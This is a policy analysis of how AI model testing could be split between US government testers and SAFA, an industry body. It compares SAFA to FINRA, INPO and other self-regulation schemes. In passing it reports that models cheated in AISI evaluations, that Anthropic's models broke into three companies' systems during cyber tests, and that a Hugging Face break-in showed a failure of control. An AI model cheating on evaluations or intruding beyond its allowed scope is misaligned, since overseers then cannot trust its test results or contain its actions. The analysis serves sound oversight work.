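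### The British institute

Britain has a similar but less secretive arrangement. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the institute has no statutory access to models.

Before Trump signed his order, Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* described Britain's AISI as the example the White House had in mind, and reported a judgment that Britain had gone further than the United States in testing before deployment. AISI has no legal right to the models, yet it has published results on leading American systems, including its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and its finding that models cheated in its evaluations. A government tester with voluntary access can therefore publish at least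 some of its results. Voluntary access is less dependable when the results are unfavorable, because a developer that disliked a report could refuse to share its next model.

### What each side can do that the other can't

The government's clearest advantage is classified knowledge. Suppose a model finds a way into the control software of a power station. An industry tester can confirm that the attack works, but the NSA may also know whether a hostile state already has the same technique, which determines how much the model adds to the danger. SAFA's staff could obtain security clearances, but officials would still decide what to tell them.

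Officials can also apply pressure that a voluntary body can't. If SAFA found a member's model unsafe, the member could leave. The government has used export controls against Anthropic, and it is also a large customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support evaluations of AI that agencies are considering.

In principle, a public tester is also more accountable. A senator can write to the officials in charge, and a campaign group can sue for their records, whereas federal records law doesn't cover private associations. So far, though, that accountability has produced little, as the 132 redacted pages show. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An administration could more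 easily influence a tester that reported to it directly, whether to help a favored company or punish one it disliked.

AI developers have more resources for testing than the government does. They pay far more than federal salaries for the same skills, and they already own the hardware their models run on. Their researchers also work with the models every day, so they learn early which tools and instructions produce the best performance. A government team that receives a nearly finished model for a month has to learn this from the developer or work it out itself.

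Speed is a less certain advantage of industry testing. A company can start a test without waiting for an agency to approve a budget, but a small public team can evidently also work quickly when it already has the model and has nothing to negotiate. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its findings on 1 May.

### Three ways to divide the work

SAFA's working group had not decided how far to supplement CAISI, and some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources. 李 reports that one person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the whole exercise and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. Each arrangement below would give SAFA a different job.

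**Industry tests and CAISI checks.** SAFA, or assessors it approved, would test every frontier model, and CAISI would repeat some of the tests. This would suit an office with limited resources, but the value of the repeats would depend on how CAISI chose them. Suppose an assessor ran 20 tests and CAISI repeated four at random. If three of the 20 results were wrong, CAISI would have about a 51% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one was wrong, the chance would be 20%, and CAISI would have to repeat 18 tests to raise it to 90%. Random checks can therefore expose a generally careless assessor but will often miss a single serious error. CAISI would do better to repeat the tests on which a mistake would be most dangerous.

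CAISI could also confirm every result and still miss a problem if SAFA's members had left a worrying scenario out of the standard. It would need the freedom to add its own tests and to publish disagreements with SAFA. The reported pause in June makes the freedom to publish look fragile.

**CAISI tests to industry standards.** SAFA would write the methods and leave the testing to the government. The companies could contribute what they know about getting the best performance from a model, but the grader would not work for the developer or for an assessor the developer pays. NIST already asks for public comment on its draft methods, so the companies could start without a new body by helping to improve the draft on uplift.

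This arrangement would give the most work to the government, which SAFA's planners think is short of resources. It would also let the companies decide what the government looked for, a serious drawback if they would prefer not to measure the worst risks. The companies couldn't write the classified cyber benchmarks. At most, the arrangement would cover tests that can be public, unless Congress or the industry gave CAISI considerably more money. Industry money would bring back some of the dependence on companies that government testing is supposed to avoid.

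**Each would cover different risks.** The government would run the tests that need secret knowledge, mainly those for hacking and weapons. SAFA would test for deception, cheating at work and how models behave inside the companies, all of which require long access to staff and training records. This division suits each side's strengths and is close to current practice. The executive order concentrates on cyber capabilities, while METR and Apollo Research study how models behave during development.

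Testing a model's hacking ability would be hard to separate from testing its conduct. The Hugging Face break-in showed both hacking ability and a failure of control. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. If the government assessed only ability and SAFA assessed only conduct, each might miss how dangerous the combination was. They would need to share results, but an NSA official could not pass a classified finding to a SAFA employee who lacked security clearance.

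Dividing testing by risk, with CAISI repeating SAFA's most important tests, looks like the most workable arrangement. The government wouldn't have to match the laboratories' spending, and the companies would not be the only ones judging whether their models are safe. It would also need little new law, since CAISI already has agreements with all three of SAFA's founders. The government would have to choose which office represents it, because the NSA now decides which models are covered while CAISI has most of the working relationships with developers.

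This arrangement would still leave a gap in testing open-weight models. The White House framework reportedly excludes them, and SAFA's first round would reportedly leave out many of them. CAISI tests some, but the Chinese models it has reported on were already available to download. By then, a warning can do little more than help a business choose a different model.

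## How would a body modelled on FINRA work?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and help to run it, but federal law requires them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overrule it. An AI body with the same powers would need an act of Congress. SAFA, as reported, would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor.

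### FINRA's legal basis, size and board

FINRA's legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to let associations of brokers register with the SEC and then write and enforce rules for their own members. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered the following year. Membership was voluntary, but the Act encouraged it by letting members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress did not require nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join until 1983. FINRA took over in 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

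Expulsion from FINRA now effectively bans a firm from the securities industry, as Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* explains. FINRA's other powers depend on this one, because firms pay their fines and let examiners in knowing they could lose the right to trade if they refused.

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people working for them. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, after buyouts and other cuts removed about 500 in a year. Its operating revenue was $1.66 billion, most of it from fees on the firms, and it must file any new fee with the SEC. Fines brought in another $77.6 million. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets pay, so staff have less reason to fine firms to raise money.

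The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue was less than FINRA spends in a day. An AI body with a few members wouldn't need thousands of examiners.

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors by firm size (three small, one mid-size and three large), so the biggest firms can't fill all of those seats. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but they may have worked in the industry before. The current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the board rarely includes people known mainly as investor advocates.

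The public majority on FINRA's board goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and that traders had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. It argues that NASD's sale of Nasdaq, completed in 2006, removed the conflicts that led to the public-majority rule. Because the SEC may soon approve the change, people who want a "FINRA for AI" should say whether they want its board to have a public or an industry majority.

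### One rule, from proposal to approval

A recent change to the rules on day trading shows how the SEC's supervision works. The old rule applied to margin accounts, in which customers trade partly with money borrowed from the broker. A customer who bought and sold the same security on the same day at least four times in five business days had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. Customers and firms had long complained that the rule was outdated.

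| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | FINRA asks for comments on the old rule |
| 29 December 2025 | FINRA files a replacement with the SEC |
| 14 January 2026 | The SEC publishes the proposal, opening 21 days of public comment |
| 18 March | FINRA answers the comments |
| 2 April | FINRA amends the timetable for introducing the rule |
| 14 April | The SEC approves the amended rule |
| 4 June | The rule takes effect, and firms that need more time have until October 2027 |

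The dates come from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) and FINRA's (2026) notice of the change. Before filing a rule, FINRA staff typically take the proposal to committees of member firms and then to the board. The SEC checks whether the rule is consistent with the Exchange Act, and can ask for changes or reject it.

The process gives the public a say, but it would be too slow for AI tests. The new rule began to apply 20 months after the first request for comments. The SEC alone generally has up to 240 days after publication to decide, while Hassabis wants to update the evaluations about every 90 days. A supervisor could approve the general method and leave the body free to change individual questions. FINRA's account of rulemaking also describes a faster route, in which some rules take effect on filing and the SEC has 60 days to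 consider suspending them. An AI body would probably need that route for most of its technical work.

### One violation, from examination to appeal

In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. If staff find a violation, they can settle with the firm or bring charges before a hearing panel, which may include people from other member firms. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has both industry and non-industry members. A broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

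FINRA banned Eric Smith, the founder of a financial consulting company, from the securities industry and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution. The SEC sustained both sanctions. Smith argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected that argument in 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Smith also wanted a jury trial, which the court refused on procedural grounds, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026) reports.

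The SEC sometimes overrules the private bodies it oversees. In a case involving the country's largest clearing agency, rather than FINRA, it upheld the agency's decision to block a broker from its services but cancelled the fine (Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban*). A developer that thought its rivals had used a test to hold back its product would want the same kind of appeal.

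FINRA mostly disciplines individuals. In 2025 it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but suspended only four firms and expelled one. It can therefore remove a dishonest broker while the firm stays open. The AI proposals have no real equivalent, because the bodies they describe would judge models and companies. The closest is SAFA's reported plan to set qualifications for auditors, which would let it disqualify a careless one.

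### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis says the industry funding for his body would have to be "substantial" to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't say who would appoint them, whether the laboratories could outvote them, or how many seats each group would get, which FINRA's history suggests matters a lot.

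The voluntary review would become compulsory once the body had shown that its assessments were "effective and robust". FINRA's membership took a similar path, but over 45 years. Hassabis expects a much quicker change, yet he sets no date and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. If the laboratories had a say, they could put off the compulsory stage by finding fault with the tests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from one stage to the other and for independent audits of compliance, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

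| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | Voluntary |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government, with no agency named | None |
| Money | Mostly fees on members | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Board | 11 public, 10 industry, one chief executive | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
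| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Keeping a model off the US market | None known |

In July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, to put an AI body under the SEC. The SEC has explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also supervises one for the futures industry, so Kahn overstates the case in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with such authority. Neither agency's power over self-regulators extends to AI laboratories, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before the SEC could approve an AI body's rules or hear appeals from its decisions.

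### What a private SAFA could still do

A purely private SAFA couldn't make Meta join, and a member that disliked a decision could leave. Nobody in government could correct SAFA if its tests were too lenient or unfair to a competitor. SAFA could still get some of FINRA's powers by other means.

Contracts are the most direct way to bind members. Members could agree to give SAFA access to their models, accept its fines and send disputes to an arbitrator. They could also pay a deposit that they would lose if they broke the rules. Courts would enforce reasonable terms. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can decline to renew. A promise among rivals to delay products might also break antitrust law.

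SAFA could certify models and own the mark that certified developers display. If a developer ignored a failed test, SAFA could withdraw the mark and publish its reasons. This would hurt the developer only if buyers knew the mark and cared about it. SAFA would also have to secure the right to publish in its initial contracts, because a company facing bad publicity would have a strong incentive to claim confidentiality.

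The best substitute for compulsory membership is pressure from businesses that buy or insure AI. A bank could refuse to buy uncertified models, or an insurer could charge more to cover a company that uses them. The Decoder's report on AVERI, a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, describes this as a possible route to such audits without a government mandate. This pressure could reach developers that never joined SAFA. However, customers and insurers mainly want protection from their own losses. A bank cares whether an agent leaks its data or deletes its files, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus. An insurer that caps its payouts has little financial interest in preventing losses far above the cap. Market pressure would therefore probably produce good tests of reliability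 and weaker tests for the catastrophic risks that prompted calls for a coalition.

### How much power may Congress give a private body?

If Congress created a FINRA for AI, developers could challenge it under the private nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine generally requires a government actor to supervise any private body that performs a regulatory role under a statute, according to National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024). The doctrine wouldn't affect a voluntary SAFA, because it would have no power from Congress.

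The leading recent case on FINRA's authority involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. According to Nicholson's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*, FINRA accused the firm of stealing more than $54.5 million from customers. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. FINRA later tried to expel Alpine through a faster proceeding, and Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional.

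A district court refused to stop FINRA, reasoning that the SEC could review all its decisions. But on 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine in the expedited proceeding until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review had run out (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024)). A later review would have come too late, because the expulsion would already have shut Alpine out of the industry.

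The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Alpine was likely to win on this point. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) notes that the judges were unanimous about expulsion but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority. The majority did not decide whether FINRA's officials must be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for government officers.

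FINRA has kept most of its powers since then. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. FINRA filed a change to its expulsion rules the same day (Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*). On 23 April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the constitutional claims by Alpine and its affiliate Scottsdale Capital Advisors. She ruled that their remaining claim, a right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

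The jury question is now the larger threat to how FINRA works. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must give defendants a jury trial when it seeks fines for fraud. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Smith but raised doubts about trials without juries. If courts extended *Jarkesy* to private regulators, an AI body might have to go to court to collect a fine, though it could probably still run tests and publish the results.

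Congress can therefore probably give a private AI body real power, as long as a federal agency can review its most serious decisions before they take effect. A broker can keep trading while the SEC reviews its expulsion, and FINRA can still expel it afterwards. But for AI, a review would be pointless if the developer could release an open-weight model in the meantime. Congress could instead keep the model off the market for a short, fixed period while the agency decided. A court might accept this more readily than an expulsion, since the developer could still sell its older models, but no court has ruled on such a scheme.

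### Five design problems

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), lists five problems that a FINRA-style body would have to deal with. They think the FINRA form is reasonable but that whether it works will depend on the details. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the agencies that would be involved.

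They list independence first. They compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Public seats on the board help, but the interests of the people who hold them can shift over time. Three months after they wrote, FINRA asked to end its public majority, which shows that the rule on seats can change too.

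They point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. An AI body would soon produce one, such as a working method of attack, and would be a prime target for spies. They propose that a small group with security clearances use secret intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Ratings would be public, some findings would go only to the laboratory, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. This would help with the problem that NSA officials can't share what they know with an industry tester.

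The third problem is legitimacy. Allied governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and his co-authors would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups and protect funding for assessing effects on people's rights. The seats would be fairly easy to provide, and privacy can be tested before a model's release. Effects on jobs are hard to measure at that stage because they depend on what thousands of employers later do with the model.

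The fourth problem is access and talent. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and they employ most of the people who can run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multiyear agreement covering both funding and model access, including access to internal models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. They also want stable careers for evaluators, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest.

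The last problem they raise is measurement. Benchmarks saturate and models change, so they would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a single test result, and they want the body to admit that its early findings are provisional. This is sound advice, but it weakens the case for a pass-or-fail test, because it is hard to justify keeping a product off the market based on a provisional score.

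Their main structural proposal is to give three jobs to different institutions with separate funding:

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | A standard-setter independent of the laboratories | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | The laboratories |
| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, for example the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy and Technology | Multiyear commitments that include money and model access from the laboratories |

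SAFA would combine at least two of these jobs if it wrote the standards and also ran tests. Separating the jobs looks affordable. Defining "safe" costs far less than the computers needed to test for it, so neutral funders could plausibly pay for writing the standards, where influence matters most. But people who write standards without working on the models may ask for tests that don't work. They would need regular technical advice from the laboratories, which would bring back some of the influence that separate funding is meant to remove.

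### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on a narrower conflict of interest. A developer that chooses its own auditor can drop one that is too strict. Under the proposal, published on 28 September, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms, collects fees from developers that opt in, and assigns each one an auditor.

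Brokers can't choose the FINRA examiner who visits them, and the clearinghouse would extend the same protection to outside assessors. SAFA, which reportedly plans only to set auditors' qualifications, could do the same without waiting for Congress by assigning auditors to its members from an approved list.

The proposal has two weak points. The fee is optional, so a developer that wanted to choose its own auditor could stay out. Qualified assessors are also few and specialised. If only two organisations can test properly for deception and one has a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse can only assign the other. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want the fees to pay for new entrants, but building up the supply of assessors would take years.

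They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert. This is one reason they prefer private auditors under public oversight to direct testing by an agency. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration could influence who received accreditation. The SEC would be open to the same pressure if it supervised an AI body.

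### Where the comparison with brokers breaks down

Like the securities industry, the AI industry is technical, changes quickly, and can afford to pay for its own oversight. In both industries, a scandal at one firm can damage the rest, and government staff would find it hard to oversee either without help from people who know the business.

The most important difference between FINRA and an AI body would be the number of member firms. FINRA has 3,200 members and can expel one with little effect on its fee income. If six developers funded an AI body equally, it would lose a sixth of its income when one left. The developers would also be direct rivals, so every decision about one of them would help or harm the others. An AI body therefore needs funding commitments that last several years, and it needs a public majority on its board even more than FINRA does.

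FINRA's examiners also have an easier task than AI testers. They mostly check whether a firm broke a written rule, for example by taking customers' money, and the records usually show whether it did. AI testers try to predict what a model might do later in conditions nobody has tried.

Exclusion from the American market is a weaker threat to AI developers than to brokers. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business. But a company abroad can publish a model's weights without selling anything in the United States, and a state can build a model for its own military. Kahn notes that such a model could still endanger people everywhere. The threat would work best against companies like SAFA's founders, which have large American revenues to lose and are already willing to take part.

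## Does industry self-regulation work?

Industry self-regulation has worked best where someone outside the industry could check and punish members, and has done little where members only promised to improve. AI bodies are too new for comparable studies, so the most useful evidence comes from chemicals, nuclear power, pollution audits and credit ratings. SAFA's reported design lacks most of the features that distinguished the successful schemes.

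### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. In American polls, the industry's favorable rating fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt a program called Responsible Care. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

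The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much, and using less office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time researchers studied the program.

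King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They didn't have to rely on the association for data because US law requires larger plants to report their toxic emissions to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and products, and measured how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

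Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in yearly improvement was about a tenth of the typical variation among firms. King and Lenox also compared firms that joined or left with their own records at other times. This comparison also suggested that membership slowed improvement, but chance could explain the result. The study is therefore good evidence that membership brought no large improvement and weaker evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

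Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about two points among members. King and Lenox suggest the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency.

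The program likely did so little for its own members because of adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to join. In moral hazard, a company gets the benefits of membership without doing the work, because nobody checks. King and Lenox describe a shared code as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since companies can benefit from an industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

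By 2002 the industry had made the program stricter by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security program with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses this research, cites a federal report that credits the study with helping to improve Responsible Care. Publishing embarrassing results can evidently push an industry to tighten its rules, though here it took more than a decade and depended on emissions data that companies had to disclose by law. The new rules alone don't prove that members then polluted less.

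### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox cite his findings to contrast INPO with Responsible Care.

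The most important difference was that INPO could refer a problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators that expected a referral had good reason to fix their problems first, so the small number of referrals does not show that INPO was weak.

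Government regulation also helped INPO by limiting competition between electricity companies, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. SAFA's founders, by contrast, compete fiercely. INPO had fewer companies to coordinate than the chemical industry did, and SAFA would start with even fewer.

The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than that on Responsible Care because Rees had no comparable group of reactors outside the institute. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. Some of the improvement may have come from the NRC, or from lessons that operators would have learned from Three Mile Island anyway.

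### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment to change this. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

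- each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit;
- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements would, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

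This result weakens the case for SAFA's plan to set auditors' qualifications, because Gujarat already did that. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Some auditors worked under both systems during the experiment, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So they could measure pollution correctly, but the old system gave them a reason to misreport it.

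The Gujarat experiment can't show which of the four changes to pollution audits mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. AI tests are also harder to repeat than pollution readings. A second team can rerun a standard set of jailbreaks, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat's regulator could act on better audits by closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity. An AI body with no regulator behind it would have less use for the same information.

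Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest, since the company issuing a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Nguyen and colleagues use them to warn about an AI body that depends on industry money. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this conflict. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its more commercial ratings team, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

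Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but their findings are consistent with it. The reforms that followed mostly left the payment system alone. After a series of corporate accounting scandals, Congress passed a law in 2002 that put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit with the power to license, investigate and fine them. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed what auditors gain by pleasing their clients.

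### What SAFA's design includes

| Condition | Evidence that it matters | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Responsible Care never expelled anyone, and its members improved no faster than outsiders | None known |
| A regulator in the background | INPO could refer an operator to the NRC, which could shut a reactor | No government oversight |
| Auditors the audited company doesn't choose | Gujarat's new system, which included random assignment, cut false passes by about 80% | Qualifications for auditors, but no known plan to assign them |
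| Shared harm from one member's accident | Chemical and nuclear companies both had it, with very different results | Partly present |

Shared harm seems to explain why companies form self-regulatory bodies better than it explains whether those bodies work. Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry, but the program that followed did little to change its members. King and Lenox suggest this is because the companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect with publicity instead of cleaner plants. AI developers have the same temptation to rely on publicity, and they share the harm less fully because customers who lose confidence in one developer's model may buy a rival's.

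The threat of government intervention backs SAFA, but that threat is unpredictable. The White House reportedly left open the possibility of stepping in later, and its export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that it can. This gives developers some reason to behave responsibly. But Rugaber and colleagues reported that, on the day of the White House accord, Trump promised he would "never stifle" the technology. INPO's members knew that a bad inspection could lead to NRC involvement, but a developer that fails a SAFA test has no comparable way of knowing what the government would do.

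The companies could fix part of this without a new law. They could agree in advance that SAFA will report a serious failed test to the government, and they could let SAFA assign their auditors and pay them from a common fund. If the final design includes both steps, SAFA would be much closer to INPO than to Responsible Care.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently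 scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nine other companies | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Companies also averaged only 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their best area was marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images, and the other half averaged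 83.9%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would have scored zero on it if it disclosed nothing, even though keeping security details secret is sometimes sensible. The study also can't establish that the commitments changed companies' behavior, because companies may have done many of these things anyway. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

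The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the others. The Forum only admits companies that publish safety guidelines, so its members were always likely to do well in a study of published evidence. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that the Forum differs from Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than outsiders. King and Lenox had emissions figures that every large plant had to report, whether or not it belonged to the association. No equivalent data exist for AI, so researchers can't yet run the same test on the Forum or SAFA.

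Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do, fit the kind of company that signs, and let the public verify the result. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing. For the White House accord of September 2026, those reports would be due by the end of March 2027. Under the accord, auditors send their findings to a committee of each company's own board, and the reported terms include no commitment to publish them.

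Later pledges have similar weaknesses, including the company frameworks that the Future of Life Institute faulted in the summer of 2026. The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026). The ten principles commit developers to "a human-centred approach", a phrase so broad that compliance is hard to judge unless the companies also say what would count as a breach.

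### Companies that rewrote their pledges

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its original safety policy of September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

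OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve, and its argument fits Amodei's later appeal for developers to slow down together. But the change shows how little a voluntary pledge can guarantee. The company that made the promise also decided when competition had made it unwise to keep, and a company is most likely to decide this when a pause would be expensive.

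Companies sometimes hold back without a binding rule. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord. Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The halt is evidence that safety concerns can affect a commercial decision, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to release something better.

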